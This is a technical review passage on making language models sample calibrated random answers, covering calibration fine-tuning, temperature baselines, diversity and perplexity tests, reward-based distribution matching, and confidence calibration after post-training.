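| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.313 | 0.237 | 0.209 | 10% | 75% | 76% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.356 | 0.177 | 0.166 | 85% | 93% | 90% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.246 | 0.097 | 0.116 | 96% | 100% | 100% |
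| Gemma-3-27B | 0.241 | 0.104 | 0.120 | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.168 | 0.196 | 0.186 | 63% | 89% | 91% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.635 | 0.149 | 0.112 | 99% | 100% | 100% |

Both versions reduced the error in all 12 models. The largest reductions are misleading because a few extreme answers can dominate this measure. GPT-OSS-20B once answered with about 10³¹ when the mean of the distribution was 1, and similar outliers explain the high starting error of Llama-3.2-3B. More typically, the error fell by a factor of two to four. Better formatting can't explain these reductions, since the error also fell sharply in models that already gave valid numbers almost every time.

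This is good evidence that the models learned something about the shapes of distributions. In one of the held-out families, the Zipf distribution, small numbers are much more common than large ones, so a model that spread its answers evenly would do badly. The best models had become much better at sampling, but they still had roughly ten times the error of a perfect sampler and were not reliable random number generators.

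The improvement also held when the researchers wrote the parameters in a data format, turned the request into a question, and added an irrelevant sentence about the weather. For every model, the fine-tuned versions had a lower KL divergence from the target on their worst wording than the starting checkpoint had on its best.

A comparison with Zhang and colleagues' training, which uses uniform targets, supports training on targets of many shapes. When Baldelli and colleagues applied Zhang and colleagues' training to Qwen3-14B, the error fell to 0.196, about twice the error after soft-target Calibration Fine-Tuning, despite seven times as many steps. The test favored Calibration Fine-Tuning, however, because it used the same style of prompt as that method. On Zhang and colleagues' tasks, when neither method had trained on the task being tested, each method produced the higher average entropy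 in two of four models. Uniform targets thus seem to be enough to spread answers over a list, but not to match a distribution of a particular shape.

### Why a higher temperature is not enough

If the starting checkpoints' only problem were that their distributions were too sharp, a higher temperature would fix them without training. Baldelli and colleagues tried seven temperatures from 0.5 to 5 on every starting checkpoint. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 reduced Qwen3-14B's error only from 0.246 to 0.229. At 3 its error was 0.209, but no model gave valid numbers more than 30% of the time, and at 5 the models gave almost no valid numbers.

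Temperature fails partly because it can't change the ranking of the tokens, and partly because it flattens every position by the same rule. In the three-answer example, the first token may need a flatter distribution, but the end marker after a 3 should stay certain. Suppose the end marker has a probability of 99.9% and a thousand other tokens share the rest equally. Its probability drops to 50% at temperature 2 and to 9% at temperature 3. Fine-tuning can flatten the first token's distribution without flattening the one after the 3.

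The researchers also gave temperature an unrealistic advantage by choosing the best value for each prompt after seeing the results. Qwen3-14B's error then fell to 0.133, still higher than the 0.097 and 0.116 after fine-tuning. Both versions of the training beat the best temperatures in ten of the 12 models, all except the two smallest Qwen and Gemma models. The margin for Qwen3-14B is small, but the researchers also ignored how many answers were valid when they chose the temperatures.

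Prompting was less reliable than soft-target training. String Seed of Thought, a prompting method, has the model write a random string and then reason from it to an answer. On six of the held-out families, this reduced Qwen3-14B's error from 0.246 to 0.164, while soft-target training reduced it to 0.085. Only 60% of Qwen3-14B's prompted answers were valid, and only 8% of Qwen3-8B's were. Each prompted answer also required a long passage of reasoning.

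An ordinary random number generator can draw numbers from a stated distribution exactly, using less compute than any of these methods. Baldelli and colleagues consider their method useful mainly when no one can list the valid answers in advance, such as when a user asks for a random city.

### Random answers in words

To find out whether training on numbers carries over to such requests, Baldelli and colleagues wrote 102 prompts asking for a random animal, food, landmark and so on, and sampled 100 answers to each. They counted how many first tokens it took to cover 90% of the probability, and what share of the answers were distinct:

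| Starting checkpoint | First tokens, before | Soft | Hard | Distinct answers, before | Soft | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 45 | 711 | 502 | 57% | 45% | 46% |
| Qwen3-14B | 3.5 | 536 | 194 | 11% | 49% | 36% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 2.3 | 63 | 39 | 6% | 40% | 30% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 85 | 86 | 84 | 53% | 18% | 18% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 29 | 86 | 79 | 36% | 19% | 18% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28 | 289 | 212 | 36% | 73% | 77% |

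In Qwen3-14B, the average number of first tokens per prompt rose from 3.5 to 536, but a minority of prompts with very wide distributions pulled up the average. The median rose from 2 to 211. Under both versions of the training, the share of distinct answers rose in eight of the 12 models, usually by a factor of two to seven.

The probability spread unevenly, though. When asked for a random weekday, Qwen3-14B originally answered "Wednesday" 80% of the time. After either version of the training, its most common answer still came up about 40% of the time, compared with 14% for an even choice. The four most common cities made up 74% of Gemma-3-27B's answers before training, and their share fell to 15% with soft targets and 24% with hard ones.

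In other cases, the training spread probability too widely. Zhang and colleagues' tasks come with lists of valid answers, and soft-target training reduced the share of Qwen3-14B's answers that were on those lists from 80% to 65%. Two of the six lists were incomplete, so some of the new answers were valid. But Baldelli and colleagues accept that answers outside the other four lists were real errors. Training meant to calibrate a model could therefore leave its distribution over weekdays too concentrated while making its distributions on other tasks too flat.

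The smallest Qwen model and both Llama models gave fewer distinct answers after training. In Llama-3.2-3B this happened even though the number of different first tokens tripled. One possible reason is that counting first tokens does not measure how evenly the probability is spread. A model can give one answer most of the time and divide the remaining probability among dozens of rare tokens. Different first tokens can also begin the same word, and the model may have become more certain about the rest of the word. Before training, the Llama models also gave more varied answers than every other model except Qwen3-0.6B, so they had less repetition for the training to correct.

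### When distinct answers are less useful

NoveltyBench tests whether extra variety is useful. Each model answers each of 1,100 prompts ten times. A classifier groups the answers that are functionally the same, and a reward model rates their quality. The utility score counts only the first answer in each group and gives less weight to later answers, so repeating a good answer adds nothing to the score.

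Utility rose in eight of the 12 models under both versions of the training. In Qwen3-14B, it rose from 3.39 to 4.10 with soft targets and to 3.85 with hard ones. For the prompt "List a capital city in Africa", the original model mostly named Abuja and Cairo, while the hard-target version added Addis Ababa and Nairobi.

The clearest failure is GPT-OSS-20B, where the average number of distinct answers rose from 5.1 to 8.6 out of ten with soft targets, but utility fell from 3.79 to 2.18. When asked to recommend one car from 2023, the hard-target version suggested a "Honda Escape Hybrid Convertible", which doesn't exist. The automatic scores aren't fully reliable, and Baldelli and colleagues note that the original model scored well on this prompt even though it mostly repeated two cars. Even so, inventing a car is worse than repeating one. Utility also fell in Qwen3-0.6B and the two Llama models,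 the same models whose random answers had become less distinct.

### Soft and hard targets at the same training length

In most of these tests, soft targets produced more variety than hard targets. That might seem to favour showing the model all the probabilities at once, but the hard-target models had trained for ten times as many steps. Baldelli and colleagues acknowledged when they first presented the work that this made the two versions hard to compare. They later retrained four models on soft targets for 2,016 steps, close to the 1,988 steps of hard-target training. The table gives the median number of first tokens on the random-answer prompts:

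| Starting checkpoint | Before | Soft, 189 steps | Soft, 2,016 steps | Hard, 1,988 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 5.5 | 466 | 166 | 151 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2 | 211 | 54 | 91 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3 | 25 | 10 | 12 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 | 166 | 38.5 | 151 |

With longer training, most of the soft targets' advantage disappeared. Qwen3-14B's utility on NoveltyBench also fell from 4.10 to 3.82, just below the hard-target score of 3.85. Baldelli and colleagues conclude that the differences between the two versions on these tasks come largely from training length, not the loss. GPT-OSS-20B was again an exception, though this time a favourable one. Longer training on soft targets raised its utility from 2.18 to 3.36, closer to its original 3.79.

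On random numbers, the two versions had similar errors at the same length. Soft targets reached a similar KL divergence in a tenth of the steps, though nobody tested whether hard-target training would do the same if stopped early.

Between 189 and 2,016 steps, the KL divergence on Qwen3-14B's random numbers hardly changed, but the median number of first tokens on the word prompts fell by three quarters. Training on numbers widens the distributions over words, but models that sample numbers about equally well can differ fourfold in how wide those distributions are. A developer who wanted a particular distribution over words would therefore have to train on it or test for it directly.

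### Costs in arithmetic and output format

Perplexity on the Paloma suite held steady or fell in most models, but some lost other abilities. On 100 problems from GSM8K, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell from 62% to 2% with soft targets and 3% with hard ones. The larger Qwen3 and Gemma-3 models examined in detail lost little or nothing. Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose from 86% to 90% with soft targets and 88% with hard ones, but these differences are too small to mean much on 100 problems. The average estimated GSM8K score across all 12 models fell from 0.645 to 0.529 with soft targets and 0.551 with hard ones, and GPT-OSS-20B probably accounts for close to half of the decline. Average scores on tests of general knowledge and common sense rose slightly.

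Baldelli and colleagues suspect the cause is the training format, not the change in probabilities. Every training example was a single short number without reasoning, which may have taught the models to skip the intermediate steps that arithmetic problems need. This would explain why a reasoning model suffered most. If so, mixing in worked solutions might help, but the researchers didn't test this or any other remedy.

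Training on soft targets also damaged the output format in some models. Following Zhao and colleagues, the researchers asked each model for 1,000 four-option medical questions, with the correct answers distributed evenly among A, B, C and D. Each request was separate, so a model could balance the letters only by choosing among them at random. Soft targets reduced the share of complete questions in seven of the 12 models, and in the smallest Qwen and Llama models it fell to zero. In GPT-OSS-20B, the share fell from 100% to 21%, although among complete questions the total variation distance from an even split fell from 0.166 to 0.061. In Qwen3-14B, every question remained complete and the distance fell from 0.284 to 0.184.

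Hard targets damaged the format less, reducing the share of complete questions in only three models and raising it in three others. The side effects therefore depend heavily on the model, and a developer would need to check each model for them.

### Rewarding answers that come up too rarely

Reinforcement learning usually narrows a distribution, but it can teach one if the reward for an answer depends on how often the model already gives it. Arabi and colleagues sample a group of responses to each prompt and give each response the reward

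A = 2 ( p(x) − f(x) )

where p(x) is the target probability of its answer x, and f(x) is the share of the other responses in the group that gave the same answer. Suppose a coin should land heads 30% of the time, and 6 of 11 responses are heads. For each of those, 5 of the other 10 are also heads, so the reward is 2 × (0.3 − 0.5), or −0.4. Each tails response earns 2 × (0.7 − 0.4), or 0.6. Training makes tails more common until the shares match the target, apart from a small bias that shrinks as the group gets larger.

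With this reward, the probability that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct gave to heads for the 0.5% coin fell from 68% to 4%, a large improvement but still eight times too high. Arabi and colleagues report that training directly on the target probabilities also matched the targets but damaged the model's general abilities, whereas their method largely preserved them. Their evidence comes from a small model, and small models were also generally among the worst affected in Baldelli and colleagues' experiments.

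The same idea works alongside a reward for correct answers. In *MaD-RL*, Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3 model to solve mathematics problems while writing its solutions in five languages in chosen proportions. When they rewarded only correctness, a nearly even mix of languages collapsed into Chinese on one set of problems and Spanish on another. They point out that an entropy bonus can restore the spread but can't set the proportions, for example one third each for three languages and none for the other two. For uneven targets like this, rewards based on KL divergence came closer to the requested shares than rewards based on the simple difference in frequency. Neither kind of reward can directly reinforce a language that never appears in the sampled responses. Because the starting checkpoint wrote almost all its solutions in English, they first had to use SFT to make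 it write in all five languages.

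## The Paloma test of whether calibration training only flattens probabilities

After Calibration Fine-Tuning, most models spread their probability over many more first tokens when asked for a random city or animal. Training on spread-out numeric targets may simply have made the models less certain about everything. They would then name a wider range of cities, but also put stray tokens in the middle of sentences. Baldelli and colleagues checked for this by measuring perplexity on text from the Paloma suite, and perplexity fell in most models. This is good evidence against a severe flattening of every distribution, but a mild flattening could also have lowered perplexity.

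### How the test worked

Baldelli and colleagues used seven of Paloma's 16 sources. WikiText-103 contains Wikipedia articles, and Penn Treebank contains newspaper text. Falcon RefinedWeb, C4 and the English part of mC4 consist of web pages, while Dolma and RedPajama mix web pages with books, papers and code. The researchers left out the sources that Paloma divides into individual subreddits, academic fields and programming languages, where uneven damage would be easiest to see.

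The researchers cut the text into windows of 2,048 tokens, with a new window starting every 1,024 tokens. The overlap lets most tokens have at least 1,024 tokens of context. Magnusson and colleagues score documents one at a time without overlap, so these results aren't comparable with other published Paloma figures. Versions of the same model can still be compared fairly because each was scored on the same windows.

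The table gives the results for five of the 12 models, with the losses pooled over all seven sources:

| Starting checkpoint | Perplexity, before | Soft | Hard | Bits per byte, before | Soft | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 9.77 | 9.54 | 9.58 | 0.763 | 0.755 | 0.757 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 56.56 | 36.34 | 47.99 | 1.367 | 1.217 | 1.311 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 25.87 | 23.53 | 24.26 | 1.102 | 1.070 | 1.080 |
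| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.15 | 15.32 | 15.45 | 0.884 | 0.888 | 0.890 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 103.7 | 99.95 | 70.17 | 1.491 | 1.479 | 1.366 |

Perplexity held steady or fell in 11 of the 12 models with soft targets and in 10 with hard targets. It rose slightly for Llama-3.2-1B with both kinds of target, and from 29.48 to 29.54 for Gemma-3-1B with hard targets.

Baldelli and colleagues argue that these results count against the idea that the training "merely flattens token probabilities across the vocabulary". They are more cautious in an appendix caption, where they write that Paloma "only rules out a global flattening". The narrower wording is better because it leaves open that the training flattened some distributions and not others. It still needs a qualification about how large a flattening the test can detect.

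### How much flattening would raise perplexity?

Suppose that training had mixed a little of the uniform distribution into every prediction:

q′(v) = (1 − ε) q(v) + ε / V

Here V is the size of the vocabulary, and ε is the share of probability that moves to arbitrary tokens. The actual token keeps at least 1 − ε of its original probability, so perplexity can rise by a factor of at most 1 / (1 − ε). If half the probability moved, Qwen3-14B's perplexity would roughly double, to between 19 and 20, which the Paloma results clearly rule out.

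However, a 1% leak would raise perplexity from 9.77 to 9.87 at most, and a small improvement elsewhere could hide the difference. The leak would be very noticeable in use, because without truncation, 87% of 200-token responses would contain at least one token drawn at random from the entire vocabulary.

Perplexity misses this because it averages over predictions of real text, whereas a single bad token can spoil a generated response. Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) prove in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* that, in the worst case, even a very small error per token guarantees little about the text a model generates. They also found that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with no instruction tuning, had a perplexity of 23.7 on real text, but the exponentiated entropy of its own long outputs was much higher, at 61.2.

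Other tests by Baldelli and colleagues are more sensitive to small leaks. After soft-target training, Qwen3-14B still gave valid numbers 99.8% of the time and complete multiple-choice questions every time, even without truncation. A 1% leak at every token would have made several percent of the numbers invalid. The check on the questions is weaker, because a stray word inside an answer option could have passed it.

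Some other models whose perplexity fell did worse on the same tests. In Gemma-3-27B, soft-target training lowered perplexity by 9%, but the share of complete questions dropped from 100% to 64%. In GPT-OSS-20B, hard-target training lowered perplexity by a third, but the share of complete questions dropped from 100% to 35%. Flattening may or may not have caused this damage, but lower perplexity on web text does not guarantee that a model's replies are intact.

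### Could flattening itself have lowered perplexity?

Flattening lowers perplexity if a model's probabilities were already too sharp, and all 12 starting checkpoints had been post-trained, which tends to make models overconfident. Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) compared three pairs of base and instruction-tuned models in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* and found that instruction tuning consistently raised confidence in answers but changed accuracy little. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that instruction tuning increased expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, by 13.1% across six pairs.

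Those two studies concern answers to questions. The closest evidence on how well a model fits running text is Sukthanker and Cameron's experiment with Qwen3-1.7B, in which raising the temperature alone cut perplexity by 27.4% on text from a larger Qwen3 model. Soft-target calibration training cut the same model's perplexity on Paloma by only 5.8%. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the texts differ, but flattening alone could plausibly produce a 5.8% reduction.

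A result of Braverman and colleagues helps to show how little excess sharpness this would take. Let g be the amount by which a model's cross-entropy on a text exceeds its mean entropy there. Let v be an upper limit on the average variance of the model's log probabilities under its own next-token distributions. Applied to single tokens, the result implies that the best temperature lowers the loss by at least

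g² / (2v)

If g is 0.4 nats and v is 3, the loss falls by at least 0.027 nats. Qwen3-14B's entire improvement on Paloma with soft targets was 0.024 nats. Baldelli and colleagues didn't report entropy on the Paloma text, so g is unknown.

The pattern across models also fits this explanation. Eight of the 12 starting checkpoints needed fewer than ten first tokens, on average, to cover 90% of the probability on the random-choice prompts. Soft-target training lowered the perplexity of all eight, by 2% to 36%. The other four needed 28 or more, and their perplexity changed by between −4% and +1%. Across all 12 models, the rank correlation between the two measures is about 0.8, so the models that began with the sharpest answers generally improved the most. This isn't conclusive, because the three largest gains were all in Gemma models, which may have something else in common, and because sharpness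 was measured on chat prompts rather than Paloma text.

Llama-3.2-1B was the only model that got worse under both versions, and excessive flattening does not obviously explain this either. Its number of first tokens hardly changed, and its answers became less varied. It started with the widest distributions of any model, so it probably had the least to gain from more spread.

The longer soft-target runs are more informative. In Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, the extra steps narrowed the distributions over first tokens again, and the improvement in bits per byte shrank by roughly 40% to 70%. In Gemma-3-12B, for example, bits per byte rose from 1.217 to 1.317, most of the way back to the original 1.367. The two larger models were still about as good at sampling numbers, which was the skill the training was meant to teach.

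One would expect this if flattening had produced much of the gain. But longer training could also have raised perplexity by making the models forget more. GPT-OSS-20B also doesn't follow the pattern, since its number of first tokens fell too but its bits per byte hardly changed, rising from 1.479 to 1.481.

### Raw web text and chat prompts

The widened distributions came from responses to requests inside a chat template, whereas Paloma consists of documents with no template or request. Fine-tuning changes the weights used for both, but a model can learn to behave differently in each setting. Perplexity on Paloma could therefore stay the same even if every chat reply had become too random. The template also affects calibration. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, applying it to the instruction-tuned models raised expected calibration error by a further 2.74%.

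Plain text is an especially poor test of GPT-OSS-20B. Unsloth's *gpt-oss-20b-GGUF* includes OpenAI's instruction to use the model only with its own chat format, called harmony, because it won't work correctly otherwise. The lack of this format in plain text probably contributes to the model's starting perplexity of 103.7. The drop to 70.17 after hard-target training may therefore mean the model became somewhat better at handling plain documents.

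A separate experiment shows that a small update can affect free-text generation. VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b into a non-reasoning base* reports that a researcher named Morris trained about 0.3% of the model's parameters on some 20,000 web documents to restore free-text generation without teaching the model anything new. Calibration training used numbers in the chat format, so it isn't clear why it would have a similar effect. Still, it would be rash to attribute the whole drop on Paloma to better calibration or to flattening.

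Gemma-3-12B's result is also odd, because its starting perplexity of 56.56 was more than twice that of both Gemma-3-4B (24.68) and Gemma-3-27B (25.87). It had the largest percentage improvement of any model, but it still predicted the text much worse after training than Gemma-3-4B had before training. It seems more likely that the training partly corrected something unusual about this checkpoint on raw text than that calibration has a general benefit.

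Skobelev and colleagues' bound on the error in diversity applies only to the distribution whose KL divergence is used to calculate it, so a good fit to web pages does not limit the error when a user asks for a random city. Calculating the bound also requires the value of the divergence, and Paloma shows only how much that value changed.

### Wide intervals and a few very high scores

Baldelli and colleagues report a wide 95% interval for every perplexity. Qwen3-14B's ran from 6.8 to 13.0 before training and from 7.0 to 12.6 after soft-target training. Gemma-3-12B's ran from 26.5 to 114.6 before and from 18.4 to 63.6 after. None of the improvements looks reliable at first sight.

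The overlap is little evidence about whether training changed perplexity, however, because each interval describes a single perplexity rather than the change. The researchers computed the intervals by resampling the seven sources and then the files within each source, so the width mainly reflects how much harder some texts are to predict than others. Suppose training lowers a model's loss from 2.00 to 1.98 nats on encyclopedia articles and from 4.00 to 3.98 on newspapers. The average loss varies between about 2 and 4 depending on which texts the resampling picks, but the improvement is always 0.02.

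An interval for the difference could therefore be far narrower. Without one, we can't tell whether Qwen3-14B's small gain or Llama-3.2-1B's small loss would also appear on other text. The intervals also leave out variation between training runs, so a second run of the same method might give a different result.

The mean perplexity of the 12 models fell from 28.1 to 25.3 with soft targets and to 24.1 with hard ones, but Gemma-3-12B and GPT-OSS-20B account for 73% of the first reduction and 88% of the second. The median is a better summary, and the median model improved by about 4% with either kind of target.

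Mean perplexity also fell much more than mean bits per byte on individual sources. On WikiText-103, training with hard targets cut mean perplexity by more than half, from 60.6 to 27.8, but cut mean bits per byte by only 4%, from 0.920 to 0.881. A few models with very high perplexities can dominate mean perplexity. Penn Treebank had the highest mean perplexity before training, at 171. Its text is artificial in that a placeholder replaces every rare word.

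Baldelli and colleagues point out that at least one version of the training improved the average on every source, and conclude that no single corpus accounts for the gains. That conclusion is fair, but each average covers the same 12 models, so a couple of them could still account for most of the improvement on every source.

### A stronger test

The simplest improvement would be to report the entropy of the model's predictions on the Paloma text beside the loss, because entropy would reveal small leaks that perplexity can't. For example, with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and a previous entropy of 2 nats, a 1% leak would raise entropy by about 0.15 nats but the loss by at most 0.01.

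The loss should also appear twice, once at temperature 1 and once with each version of the model at its own best temperature, as in Sukthanker and Cameron's calibrated perplexity. Together, the three figures separate explanations that a single perplexity mixes up:

| Effect of training on this text | Entropy | Loss at temperature 1 | Loss at best temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Same | Same | Same |
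| Uniform flattening of a model that was too sharp, without overshooting | Up | Down | Same |
| Uniform flattening of a model that was already flat enough | Up | Up | Same |
| Better predictions beyond overall sharpness | Up or down | Usually down | Down |
| Worse predictions beyond overall sharpness | Up or down | Usually up | Up |

"Uniform" here means equivalent to applying the same temperature change everywhere. Baldelli and colleagues varied the temperature of the starting checkpoints, but only to see whether this improved their random numbers.

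A single temperature for all the text would still miss contexts where the model's distributions are too sharp or too flat. For models trained with RLHF, *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* proposes predicting a separate temperature for each token, which improved calibration by 10% to 50% over earlier methods. For the Paloma test, a separate temperature for each source would be a reasonable compromise. The researchers should choose these temperatures on some of the documents and measure the loss on the others, so that they don't fit the temperatures to the test text.

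They should then compare the two versions document by document and give an interval for the average difference in each domain, including the subreddits and programming languages that the original test left out. Marin's *Perplexity Gap Analysis* describes software for this. It runs two models on the same documents, assigns each token's loss to the bytes that token covers, and reports the gap in bits per byte for each slice of the data.

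These measurements would cover only plain documents. Testing whether the training over-flattened chat replies would require repeating them on human-written responses inside the model's chat template, using some prompts with many good answers and others with only one. If the original model was too narrow, entropy should rise on requests for a random city but stay low on questions about the capital of France. If it rose by a similar amount on both, the objection would be correct for the prompts that users actually send, regardless of how perplexity on Paloma changed.

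## Calibration and diversity in deployed models

People who use a deployed model see its answers and perhaps a stated confidence, but seldom its next-token distributions. If those distributions are too sharp, the model gives wrong answers with too much confidence, and it keeps giving the same answer to requests that have many good answers. Raising the temperature helps more with the overconfidence than with the repetition.

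### Confidence before and after post-training

The usual measure of confidence calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, then compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that are right:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / N) |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here n_m is the number of answers in bin m, and N is the total. Suppose a model is 95% confident in half of its answers but gets only 80% of those right, and is 60% confident in the other half and gets 60% of those right. Its ECE is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.075.

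OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is the best-known early evidence that post-training can damage calibration. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, but post-training made the match worse. Calibration also varied between models. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), answers to which GPT-4 assigned an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with similar confidence were right only 55% of the time.

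*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) had already reported the same pattern and a simple fix. Its pretrained models, with up to 52 billion parameters, were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when each option had a letter, but replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both calibration and accuracy worse. The RLHF-trained versions appeared very badly calibrated, but sampling them at a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on three tests.

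Because the same temperature worked on all three, most of the miscalibration probably came from a fairly uniform sharpening of the distributions. Kadavath and colleagues called this a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't fix.

### What a single temperature can't repair

Suppose a model answers two kinds of question, each with two options. On history questions, the logit of its preferred answer is 5 higher than that of the alternative, which gives a confidence of 99%. On chemistry questions, the gap is 2.5 and the confidence is 92%. A temperature of 2.5 shrinks the gaps to 2 and 1, which lowers the confidence to 88% and 73%. If the model is right on 88% of the history questions and 73% of the chemistry questions, it is then perfectly calibrated.

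Now suppose the accuracies are reversed, 73% in history and 88% in chemistry. At every temperature, the model is more confident about history, where it is less accurate. At a temperature of 2.5, its average confidence equals its average accuracy, but it is 15 points overconfident in history and 15 points underconfident in chemistry. No temperature brings the ECE below 0.12.

*Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* uses per-token temperatures, which could correct this because they can lower confidence more in some contexts than in others. Like any temperature, they can't correct a model's preference for a wrong answer.

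A higher temperature does not make a model's wording more cautious. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that models still used confident phrases more often than hedged ones at the maximum temperature, probably because reward models score hedged answers lower. One open reward model gave plain answers an average score of 4.0, answers with a confident phrase 0.8, and answers with a hedge −1.9.

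### Why preference training lets confidence drift

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) explains why DPO, unlike SFT, doesn't fit a model's probabilities to its data. What DPO fits is the probability that people prefer one response to another. Its loss for a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l is

L = −log σ( β log [r(y_w) / r(y_l)] )

where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)), r(y) is the response's current probability divided by its probability at the starting checkpoint, and β is a constant.

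Suppose the starting checkpoint gives both responses a probability of 0.3. A model that changes them to 0.6 and 0.06 has the same loss as one that changes them to 0.03 and 0.003, because the loss depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, which is 10 in both cases.

DPO also doesn't keep the ratio close to people's preferences. If 70% of people prefer the first response, the loss is lowest when σ(β log [r(y_w) / r(y_l)]) is 0.7. With β = 0.1, the odds between two responses that started out equally likely become about 4,800 to 1. The formula correctly gives 70%, but a user who samples the model almost never sees the response that 30% of people prefer.

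*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) fits this account. It groups answers with the same meaning before measuring confidence, so "Washington" and "George Washington" count as the same answer. Base models and a model trained only with SFT were better calibrated than one trained with DPO.

### Recent repairs

Several newer methods use a pretrained model to guide the calibration of a deployed model, since the pretrained model is often better calibrated. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) does this without labelled answers. With Gemma-3-12B as the guide, it reduced the ECE of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, from 21.2% to 7.0%. On medical exam questions, it reduced the ECE of a Llama-3.1-8B model trained with SFT and DPO from 25.2% to 5.4%. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) also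 leaves the weights unchanged. It warns that better calibration may lead users to trust answers that are still wrong.

Other methods change the training. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tunes the model again after preference training. This gave the lowest ECE of the four methods compared, and plain DPO gave the highest. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) adjusts the model and its calibration together, using an entropy-based objective to reduce overconfidence and the original task objective to preserve accuracy.

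Parikh, Sai and colleagues (2026), in *CATTO*, instead try to prevent the drift by adding a calibration term to the DPO loss. For each token, the term is

z (1 − c) + (1 − z) c

where c is the model's highest next-token probability and z estimates whether that prediction is right. A plain right-or-wrong label provides no gradient, so they use z = σ( p(y) − p(y′) ), where y is the token in the training text and y′ is the most probable other token.

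Compared with DPO alone, this reduced ECE by 2.2% to 7.6% on data like the training data and by 1.5% to 10.4% on other data. Accuracy rose by 3.2% on average. The improvement over the best competing version of DPO was much smaller, at 0.2% to 1.2% on data like the training data and 1.2% to 5.1% on other data.

The results are encouraging, but a calibrated model doesn't minimize the added term. If a prediction is right 80% of the time and the model's confidence in it is c, the term averages 0.8(1 − c) + 0.2c. This is 0.32 at the calibrated confidence of 0.8 and 0.20 at complete certainty. The term is lowest at complete certainty whenever a prediction is more likely right than wrong. Its benefit may come mainly from lowering confidence in predictions that are usually wrong.

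Squared error doesn't have this flaw, since 0.8(1 − c)² + 0.2c² is lowest at exactly 0.8. *ConfTuner* (2025) uses it to train models that state their confidence as a number from 0 to N:

L = Σ_i q_i (y − i/N)²

Here q_i is the probability that the model outputs the number i, and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if wrong. The loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to its true chance of being right. A model that is right 80% of the time should always output 80 out of 100, so the ideal distribution over the output number is completely sharp.

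A model can state more varied confidences without being better calibrated. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compared training on raw responses, where confidences of 0 and 1 dominate, with training on a balanced set. Balancing cut the share of stated confidences at the extremes from 76% to 14% and raised the effective number of different values from 3.3 to 29.9, but calibration error hardly changed. The wider spread is useful because it gives later reinforcement learning more values to choose from.

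All these repairs concern how often an answer is right. *Full-ECE* (2024) notes that ECE mainly considers the most probable token, although sampling can produce any token. A model could therefore have a very low ECE and still give its less likely tokens the wrong probabilities, which matters when a request has many good answers.

### Quizzes, synthetic people and security patrols

Zhao and colleagues, whose models included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, got slightly better random numbers when they requested 1,000 in a single response instead of requesting each one separately. With the single response, the median model passed on 7% of the distributions and the best on 40%. A model writing a long list can compensate for the numbers already in its context, but requests from different users don't share a context.

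The test was strict enough that a model could fail with a small error. With 1,000 draws from a coin that should land heads 70% of the time, a model fails if it gives heads 74% of the time. But many of the errors were large. When the draws from this coin were made in separate requests, seven of the 11 models were off by about 30 percentage points, as far off as a model that always gives heads.

Zhao and colleagues found similar errors in more practical tasks. When models wrote medical quiz questions, they favored certain positions for the correct answer, which a student could exploit. GPT-OSS-120B put the correct answer at C 55% of the time and at A less than 5% of the time, while GPT-4o put it at B 47% of the time and at D less than 6%.

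In another test, the models wrote 1,000 descriptions of people in coats, as prompts for an image generator. The instructions specified the distribution of each attribute:

| Attribute | Target | GPT-4o | Llama-4-Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 49.5% | 75.0% | 2.8% |
| Hispanic | 20.0% | 0.0% | 42.9% |
| Asian | 6.5% | 33.5% | 4.7% |
| Green coat | 14.3% | 54% | 55% |
| Standard deviation of height | 10 cm | 3.0 cm | 1.5 cm |

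The two models erred in opposite directions on gender and on the share of Hispanic people, so their combined output might look balanced on both, but the heights would still vary far too little.

Gu and colleagues show what a biased choice can cost when someone is trying to exploit it. They asked three Gemini models to guard four servers by inspecting one at random, and repeated the request 1,024 times. An attacker who has studied the pattern attacks the server with the lowest inspection probability, so the attack succeeds with probability

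1 − min_i p_i

Inspecting four servers equally often limits an attacker's success rate to 75%. Gemini-3.1 Pro inspected server C 70% of the time, B 30%, and the other two almost never, so an attacker targeting the least-inspected server would succeed 99.9% of the time. The rate would be 96.6% against Gemini-3 Flash and 99.9% against Gemini-3.5 Flash. The prompt stated that each server should have an equal chance of inspection, so the models didn't have to work out the right strategy.

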